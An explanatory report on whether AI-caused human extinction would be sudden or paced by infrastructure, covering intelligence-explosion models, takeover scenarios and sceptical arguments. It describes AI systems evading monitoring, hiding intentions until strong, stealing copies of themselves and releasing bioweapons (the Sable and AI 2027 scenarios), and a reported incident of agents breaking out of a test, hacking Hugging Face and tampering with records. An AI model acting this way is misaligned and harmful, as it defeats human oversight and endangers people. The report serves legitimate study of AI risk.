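# Sudden Human Extinction from AI and the Slower Pace of Infrastructure

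## The two claims and what each has to show

Human extinction from artificial intelligence is the hypothesis that AI systems could cause the death of every human. It mostly concerns superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which would outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work. Researchers who take the hypothesis seriously disagree about how fast extinction would happen. Some expect it to come quickly and with little warning. Others answer that power grids, factories, supply chains and institutions change over years or decades, and that even a very clever machine would have to act through them. The disagreement is partly real and partly a result of using "sudden" to mean several different things.

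### The dispute in September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

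Jacob Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, but not fake. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what it might do as the race tightened.

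The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. In the post, printed in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He limited the estimate in a further post, printed in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, where he called the risk from present models low. He worries about superintelligence that results from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

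Hubinger is therefore closer to some of the sceptics than one might think. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* cites a contributor to *MIT Technology Review* who sees no realistic pathway from present-day AI capabilities to everyone's death. Hubinger's follow-up is compatible with that view. The two sides disagree about systems that don't exist yet and how soon they will be built.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, means "everyone" literally. He spoke of "the last human drawing the last breath" to the reporter T.M. Brown, whose CNN wire story Scripps News published on 17 September, and called this the most likely outcome. He is much less sure about the date. "It could be a couple of years, could be a dozen years," he said in an NPR interview, WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers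 warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. His prediction of extinction therefore does not depend on a particular date.

The sceptics Brown interviewed wanted a mechanism. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could prove wrong. On nuclear weapons, she said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in on a USB drive. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, said that to turn the design for a virus into a pathogen, somebody has to assemble the parts in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment, and that one misplaced part ruins the whole. Blueprints for chemical weapons are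 already on the internet, he added, but the weapons stay rare because laws and police control the supplies. He wants a "chain of physical evidence" before anyone makes policy.

Coxon has conceded part of this. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Soares concedes none of it, because he thinks the details don't matter. He thinks the system he fears would start with almost nothing and develop its own weapons by methods people have not thought of, an argument Xing calls handwaving.

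Soares has a point about prediction. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to name the move that will decide the game. But chess moves take no time to carry out and meet no physical obstacles. In the physical world, even a brilliant plan may need six months of fermentation or a part that only one factory makes. The comparison therefore supports a forecast of who would win, but it gives no date and hardly any information about how long the contest would last. As for Khlaaf's demand, nobody can test extinction itself by waiting to see whether it happens, but researchers can test many of the steps towards it, such as whether an AI can guide a novice through laboratory work or how fast a robot factory can copy itself.

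### Extinction, takeover and the point of no return

The figures that circulated in September refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's is for every human dying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. Scholars also use the terms inconsistently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat", apparently as synonyms, and proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Leonard Dung, by contrast, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and mentions extinction only as one example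 of how. This report uses three terms to distinguish these outcomes.

*Extinction* means the death of every human. A plague that killed 99% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because about 83 million people would survive.

*Takeover* means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. It would be a takeover if AI systems ran a country's banks, ministries and army and every attempt to remove them failed, even if the shops stayed open throughout.

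The *point of no return* is the moment after which humans can no longer regain control. Soares's example is a population of robots that can build power plants, factories and more robots. At some point as they multiply, he told Brown, "you silently cross the point of no return," after which people can no longer switch the AI off. This could happen before anyone has died and without anyone noticing.

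### The strongest form of each claim

The best-known statement of the sudden claim is a 2022 sentence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful mind would be at least as deadly as if everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". The sentence describes how badly people would lose, though readers often take it as a forecast. Just before it, Yudkowsky sketches a method in which an AI orders custom proteins by email and gets someone to mix them into the beginnings of microscopic machines, which spread through the air and strike on a timer. He offers this as a lower bound, the least he thinks such a mind could manage. Proof that the machines are impossible would therefore leave his main argument intact, but it would remove the only reason in that passage to expect everyone to die within seconds. An AI's superior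 skill may be grounds for expecting defeat, but a claim about timing needs an account of the physical steps.

The strongest version of the sudden claim starts with AI that improves AI, which may produce a superhuman system within years. Such a system may have goals that more computers would serve and human survival would not. It would do better to look cooperative until it was sure of winning, so people would see little warning, and they would get no second attempt because losing is final. Someone who holds this view has to show that there is at least one route by which a system could quickly gather enough physical means to kill everyone without people noticing, and that every step of that route would work. They do not have to show that the whole economy can change overnight.

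People who think infrastructure limits how quickly AI could cause human extinction can accept that AI may become superhuman and may do terrible harm. The strongest version of their argument has two parts. First, any way of killing everyone requires physical steps, such as growing cells, manufacturing machines and moving vehicles into place, and greater intelligence can speed these up only so much. Second, AI systems run on electricity and chips that people supply. A system with long-term goals would therefore have reason to keep those people alive until it could replace them, and replacing them would require building on a scale that is hard to hide.

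The infrastructure side has a harder case to make in one respect, because a single fast route to extinction would defeat it. Evidence that infrastructure is *usually* slow to build is therefore not enough. A new transmission line may take ten years, but a cargo plane can cross an ocean in a night because the airports are already there, and an attacker might need only to use what exists. The infrastructure side also has to show that people would recognise a build-up as a threat, rather than mistake it for ordinary business, and still be able to stop it.

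### Four speeds

Much of the confusion comes from not specifying what is supposed to be sudden. At least four things could be, and some could be sudden while others are gradual.

One claim is about how fast AI capability grows. The philosopher Émile Torres has suggested that human-level AI might be only "a momentary flash" on the way from weaker systems to superintelligence. Such a jump could happen entirely inside data centres, without immediately changing anything outside them.

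Another question is how fast people lose control. In September Amodei warned that within months, large numbers of AI agents might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do perhaps billions of dollars in damage. Such attacks might cost lives without ending humanity, as the Los Angeles Times piece notes, so people could quickly lose control of something important while almost everyone survived. They could also lose control gradually. Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an alternative in which smaller harms, of the kind people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy, build up until they pass some critical threshold, and there may be no identifiable day when that happens.

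How fast people could be killed depends on weapons, biology and how scattered the survivors are, and has little to do with how quickly the attacker became intelligent.

The last question is how soon machines could do without people. The research group AI Impacts used Yudkowsky's "same second" line to make this distinction. It argued that if everyone died tomorrow, the AI would very likely be doomed too, since people run the grid and make the chips. One reader replied that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many. Both agree that the figure is not zero, which rules out one reading of "sudden", in which a machine wipes out humanity today and carries on.

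Three imaginary cases show how the speeds can come apart. The durations are invented.

| Case | AI capability grows | People lose control | People die | Machines can do without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plague | Over a few years | On the day of release | Within months | Not yet, so the machines soon stop too |
| Quiet build-up | Within months | In one afternoon, unnoticed | Within days, fifteen years later | After fifteen years |
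| Slow erosion | Over decades | Over decades, with no clear date | Perhaps never | Perhaps never |

In the early plague scenario, the killing is abrupt and the machines never become independent. Proof that robot factories take decades to build would count against this scenario only by showing that the AI had a motive to wait. That is a real objection, but it concerns the AI's goals rather than its abilities.

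The quiet build-up is the more awkward case, because both sides could claim it. The factories took fifteen years to build, as the infrastructure side said they must, but the end was sudden for the people who died. If humans really lost control on that first afternoon, the point of no return came fifteen years before the first death, and the slow construction did not make anyone safer.

Whether people could lose control that early is open to dispute. As long as the machines needed people to keep the power on, people who found out could presumably have cut it, so the afternoon was not a point of no return. Soares's own example fits this objection fairly well, since he places the point of no return at a stage when robots can already make more robots. The reply is that people can cut the power only if they know something is wrong, agree to act, and are willing to lose everything else that runs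 on the same computers. How much protection people get from being needed depends on those conditions at least as much as on how many years it takes to build a factory.

### Goals and capability, with or without sentience

None of this requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) defines the threat as an artificial system with both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity. He traces the view that an AI would be such a threat because it is conscious to a common confusion of consciousness with intelligence. The objective can be mundane and need not involve hatred. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system built to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper clip factories. Soares's version is a system with any goal that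 more computers would help it reach, and no reason to keep the planet habitable for people.

Deception doesn't require a mind that feels, either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates consciousness from situational awareness, which is a model's ability to report facts about itself, tell whether someone is monitoring it, and adjust what it does. Researchers can observe this ability in a model's behaviour. An unconscious system that had it could still behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

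Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share of them tie loss of control to mental states such as consciousness or sentience. One author in their sample defines intelligent machines as sentient ones. Another expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality, and a third divides history at the point when machines become self-conscious. The reviewers complain that such papers tend to assume machine consciousness without showing how it could arise. The complaint is fair, but it does not apply to an argument like VanRullen's, which does not assume machine consciousness.

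A more interesting possibility is that *beliefs* about sentience affect the risk. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that AI which is provably non-conscious, and has good reason to believe so, would be safer. An AI that believed it was conscious, or a company that believed this of its AI, might conclude that the AI's interests outweigh everyone else's and that killing all humans was morally correct. Here too the danger comes from the belief, and an unconscious system could act on a false one. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) likewise separate whether AI is conscious from whether society believes it is, and they list human disempowerment among the risks that follow from the answers. People who believed machines had feelings might, for instance, hesitate to switch them off. That would affect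 how fast people lose control, but hardly change how fast a laboratory can grow a virus or a factory can build robots.

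## Theory: why AI might outrun the physical world

To take the world by surprise, AI would have to improve much faster than the factories and institutions around it. The usual explanation for how this could happen is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. People have argued about this loop for sixty years, mostly without data. They now have some data, but not enough to settle the argument.

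### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The passage gives no timetable and does not mention factories.

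Eliezer Yudkowsky defined an intelligence explosion as occurring when mental effort spent on improving minds speeds up the returns on that effort, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The same study notes that many AI researchers reject the idea. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a similar account, in which a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, that effort grows as the system becomes more intelligent. In Bostrom's sketch of what might come next, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when it is too strong to need secrecy.

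Much of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concerns why the system's goals would go wrong. As Kraus (2025) summarises the reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, engineers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave, so the finished system may pursue goals its makers never chose.

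The argument has four steps. First, AI takes over AI research. Second, its abilities compound as each system builds a better one. Third, it acquires resources outside the data centre. Fourth, people try to stop it and lose. Economists have modelled the research loop. Estimates of how fast an AI could build things in the physical world are much rougher, and predictions about the final conflict rest on little besides analogy.

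### A simple model of the loop

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

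Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the amount of new research required also grows by that factor each time. The workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so each one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Say the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

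| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About 29 months | About 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 2 months | About 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | About 8 days | About 20 months |

Writers on the subject treat r = 1 as the threshold for an explosion, because progress accelerates above it and slows below it. But when r is close to 1, ten doublings take about five years either way, slightly less if r is above 1 and slightly more if it is below. For people to experience the change as sudden, r has to be well above 1, or the loop has to run for a long time.

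Taken literally, the bottom row implies that infinitely many further doublings would fit into the three weeks after the tenth. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. He shows that it would require the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop from one system to its successor, to shrink towards zero. If the generation time stays fixed, even enormous gains in each round never add up to infinite growth in a finite time. Ord also describes growth that outpaces every exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If A stands for capability and the rate of improvement is A log A, capability rises as an exponential of an exponential.

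Generation times are not currently close to zero. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that approach can go. The delay rules out infinite growth, but a company that could replace its model only every three months might still make dangerously large improvements each time.

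The same group estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. If one researcher's working day takes about half a million tokens, that is enough for twenty million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than present systems do.

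### What r might be

Most estimates of r come from two research groups, Forethought and Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects them. For Forethought, Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Houlden estimated 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's researchers estimated 0.83 from computer chess in 2024. Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Only the language model estimate has a 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

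Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are imperfect. They measured research effort partly by counting papers, which misses ideas that cross between fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Counting such outside effort might raise r. Chan and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. All the estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress that researchers credit to software may be due to the added computing power.

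Chan and colleagues nevertheless average Ho and Whitfill's figures and calculate that, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one would take about 24% less time than the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

That result depends on how progress scales with the number of researchers, as well as on r. The averaged figures imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. In the standard model, as Ord sets it out, doubling the number at most doubles progress, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli makes the same assumption. Keeping r at about 1.4 but removing the more-than-proportional gain from adding researchers, the simple formula gives nearly two years instead of 17 months, so the conclusion still holds.

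Tadepalli's deeper objection is that the simple model treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output that a chip yields on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to rise fast enough. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only capability rises, a fixed number of automated researchers must cover more and more tasks.

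Tadepalli estimates that returns (r) are 3.45 for capability, well above the required threshold of 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In the simple model, ten doublings take about four years when r is 1.07. Tadepalli also drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the warning matters because published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

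### Chips and experiments

So far the model has left out computing power. In practice researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and faster thinking does not by itself add chips. Ho and Whitfill guess, from how AI companies divide their research money, that a 1% increase in computing power raises effective research by about 0.67%. If that is right and the stock of chips stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effective research by only about 26%. This cuts the effective r to a third and puts all their estimates of it below 1. In the example where the first doubling takes six months, software with an r of 1.9 would need about ten years for ten doublings, compared with 21 months without the bottleneck.

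Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their economic model. In the baseline version, cognitive work substitutes easily for chips, so the loop of AI improving AI can run. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, cognitive work and chips became strong complements, meaning that more of one achieves little without more of the other. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what works in a huge AI model by testing small ones.

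Defenders of the loop reply that this already works to some extent and that better researchers would get better at it. Chan and colleagues make this argument, while calling the evidence mixed. Another reply is that a bottleneck can allow a great deal of acceleration before stopping it. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies a formula that economists use for inputs that depend on each other. With a fairly mild dependence on chips, an unlimited supply of superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year's progress would take about twelve days. Such a limit would keep growth from becoming infinite but would not make it gradual. With the strong dependence in Whitfill and Wu's second model, there would be hardly any speed-up.

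Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so the 49% figure does not reflect any of this. A software explosion and a fizzle both seem possible, and the data do not yet show which to expect. Chan and colleagues judge that AI does not yet help with research enough to start an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

Even a successful loop would not improve every ability equally. AI research suits the loop because a system can try a change and measure the result on the same computer. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may have to wait for slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world.

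### From software to matter

Writers on AI risk have proposed several ways a superhuman system might gain the means to act in the physical world, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

The quickest route is to use people. A system with money can hire them, and one without money can deceive them or steal the money to pay them. Plenty of companies make parts or biological materials to order for customers they never meet. There is some evidence that AI systems will go after resources nobody gave them. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each of which was supposed to complete a cybersecurity test alone. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with their own records. The incident falls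 far short of managing a secret workforce for months, but it is an example of the digital steps this route would involve.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers better. This needs no new factories or machinery, but it does need the workers to cooperate.

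After that, robots and factories that make more robots and factories might set off an industrial explosion, just as AI that improves AI might set off an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with present physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, such a system could double about once a year. That would be extraordinarily fast for any economy, but multiplying a stock of robots a thousandfold would still take ten years. Doublings might get shorter as the robots improved. The estimate is an extrapolation, since no factory today builds another without people, but engineers can check it part by part.

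The last route is new biology or nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of molecules. Davidson and Hadshar think tiny machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. If their number doubled every two weeks, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty weeks. Physics permits small things to copy themselves quickly, as bacteria do, but that is no guide to how long it would take to design a new kind that builds whatever its designer wants.

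The argument relies most here on the premise that a superior mind would find a way around physical delays. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to save laboratory time by using better simulations, learning more from existing data, building in wide margins for error, and using its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that such methods could speed up the work greatly, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent microscopic self-replicating factories, especially for a system only moderately better than people. Chan and colleagues, who take the intelligence explosion very seriously, also allow that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and somebody has to create supply chains for specialised materials.

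Slow physical processes do not necessarily protect people. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person separately. Chan and colleagues use this example to argue that AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them. If factories and logistics are the slow part, the delay does more harm to the side that needs them more.

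### Starting from almost nothing

Soares's claim that a superintelligence could begin with almost nothing draws on human history. The 2025 book contains a parable in which gods play a board game with species as the pieces. The god of the early humans announces that the game is nearly won. The other gods are baffled because these creatures have no armour, claws or poison. The god of the redwoods cannot see how an animal whose body makes no rocket fuel will ever reach orbit. Humans reached orbit by making tools and using them to make better tools.

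The parable is a good answer to the claim that a mind without a body must stay weak. But like the comparison with a chess grandmaster, it is poor evidence about speed, because the god of the humans asks for two million years. The book's other comparison, which Kraus quotes, is between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army. The modern army would win easily, but it took nearly two centuries of building mines, mills and factories to make such an army possible.

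Yudkowsky and Soares reply that machines might think thousands of times faster than people. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut a year of design work to less than nine hours, but a cell culture would still grow at its usual pace. A stronger reply would be that the AI starts with the world's libraries, an internet connection and an economy that sells things to strangers, rather than with almost nothing. That makes a fast route more believable than the parable does, but it also means that the AI would at first rely on infrastructure that people built and still run.

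The final step, in which people resist and lose, also depends on what other AI agents do. Kraus points out that by the time a full superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side. Both claims are guesses, because nobody has built such systems.

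### Two stories with dates

Some writers have tried to make the argument concrete by telling it as a story. A scenario can show whether the steps fit together, roughly how long each has to take, and where the outcome depends on people making a particular mistake. It cannot show that the outcome is likely, since every added detail is another thing that may not happen. For the same reason, a flaw in one story does not refute the general argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using AI forecasts much as defence planners use a possible conflict over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how probable it is.

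The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose staff discover in late 2027 that their newest system is working against them. In one ending, the company slows down and people survive. In the other, it carries on, and these are the main stages.

| Date in the story | What happens |
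|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI becomes better than the best human programmers |
| August 2027 | AI becomes better than the best human AI researchers |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence |
| 2028 | The US and China open special economic zones for robot factories, and output heads for a million robots a month |
| Mid-2030 | The AI releases biological weapons, and most people die within hours |

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) observes that such a rapid takeoff may depend on whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, which is again the question about r and chips. In the second half of the table, superintelligence comes nine months after superhuman programming, and the physical build-up takes another two and a half years, even with governments waiving the usual rules and car plants switching to robots. The timeline assumes that people would build the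 infrastructure for the AI because each side feared the other would do so first.

The scenario's dates have since moved. Kokotajlo's own median estimate was already 2028 when it came out. In December 2025 the authors released a new forecasting model that put fully automated programming about three years later than their old model had, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. In spring 2026 they moved their estimates about a year and a half earlier. Revisions of this size are a reason not to plan around any one year, though they don't discredit a forecast of this kind. The predicted order of events has held up better than the dates, but the later stages have not yet been tested.

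The story of Sable, which takes up three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives no dates. Sable is an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when the book appeared. While its makers are running it on difficult mathematics, it works out how to plan without being detected by their monitoring systems. It later steals a copy of itself, runs the copy in secret, and supports itself with stolen cryptocurrency and the help of people it has charmed or hired. Then it gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic.

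Sable holds back from killing everyone with the pandemic because the power would go off and its data centres would stop. It spreads what looks like a mild cold but leads to cancers a month later. The survivors give AI vast amounts of computing power to search for cures and let it do the work of the sick. Sable then improves itself into a full superintelligence and acquires either enough robots or microscopic factories to manage without people, and humanity dies.

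So even in a story by two people who expect extinction, the machine keeps most of its victims alive for years because it depends on them. For the plot to work, Sable has to go unnoticed for all of that time, and Kraus finds people's behavior during those years the least convincing part. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years.

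## Theory: why infrastructure and institutions might set the pace

The case against sudden extinction starts from the premise that most of the time between having a good idea and putting it into wide use is spent testing, building, training staff and getting approval. Even if AI keeps improving, it would have to wait for these steps or find a way round them.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over decades and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that progress in a laboratory turns quickly into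 effects outside it.

They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. Diffusion begins when individuals adopt the products and may end with changes to firms, customs and laws. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. The examples below come from the slides, and the limits come mostly from the essay.

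| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Too few chips, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Products have to learn from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn and to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms have to reorganise, and governments have to change laws |

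Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on the limits to invention. They think the later stages would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Innovation can be slow when learning depends on real-world experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies collect better data, but this took more than two decades because companies could not safely let cars that drove badly learn on public roads. Much of what a business knows is also tacit knowledge, practical know-how that its workers have but that is not written down, so an AI may have to learn each industry, and sometimes each firm, separately. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict.

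Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* applies this to AI that improves AI. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the systems from the previous round. Each round would then take years, rather than the roughly three months a training run takes.

The delays are longest where mistakes can kill or ruin people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complicated models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of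 cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Regulators deliberately slow the adoption of such tools, and sometimes tighten the rules after an accident. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules required trading to halt when prices moved too far.

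In September 2025 the two restated their argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For this reason they do not expect AI that improves AI to lead to superintelligence. They also said they are making two arguments that hardly overlap. One is that better AI will not remove the barriers to adoption. The other is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this does not look especially hard. Only the argument about control bears directly on extinction, because an AI that few businesses had learned to use well might still be able to kill people.

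In a footnote to the restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near that. A year later Chan and colleagues thought the newest systems were probably getting close to starting an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, all their expectations will probably be wrong, because those expectations all rest on the same account of cause and effect.

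### Permits, courts and protest

Amar Bhidé, a scholar of business and innovation, reaches a similar conclusion from how technologies develop. He argues that they advance gradually through the dispersed efforts of many people, not in one leap by a single inventor. Thousands of people each hold part of the knowledge that keeps a steelworks or a hospital running, and no laboratory could quickly collect it all. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform every industry at once, but a weaker reason to doubt that somebody could build a weapon, which does not have to suit thousands of different customers.

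Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, applied the idea to extinction in September 2026, in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*. He argues that Bostrom's paper clip story "confuses intelligence with power". He says anyone who wanted to turn the planet into paper clip factories would need planning permission. Interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers, much as people already resist new data centres.

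Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because of better tools and knowledge. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that intelligence is necessary for power even if it is not sufficient. Powerful people hire physicists to make up for their own limits, and an AI with money could hire people too.

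### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A short formula shows how much such delays matter. Suppose that thinking takes up a share s of the time a project needs, and that AI makes the thinking k times as fast. The project then takes

(1 − s) + s/k

of its original time. Computer engineers know the same relationship as Amdahl's law. As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero, but 1 − s does not change. Here is what happens to two projects that would each take people ten years.

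| Speed of thinking | Project that is 70% thinking | Project that is 20% thinking |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | 10 years |
| Twice as fast | 6.5 years | 9 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3.7 years | 8.2 years |
| 1,000 times as fast | Just over 3 years | Just over 8 years |
| Infinitely fast | 3 years | 8 years |

Most of the gain comes from the first increases in thinking speed. In the ten-year project that is 70% thinking, making thought ten times as fast saves more than six years, and making it infinitely fast saves only about eight months more. A vastly superhuman AI would therefore not finish much sooner than a moderately superhuman one. A ten-year project could shrink to one month only if thinking took up more than 99% of the original time.

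The AI as Normal Technology newsletter gives a reason to expect s to be low in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that the parts of a job AI takes over are unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already sped them up. The main obstacles, such as regulation, remain. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

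But the formula assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before. A better planner might skip steps or do several at once. If the AI also halved the time spent on physical work in the project that is 70% thinking, the minimum would fall from three years to eighteen months.

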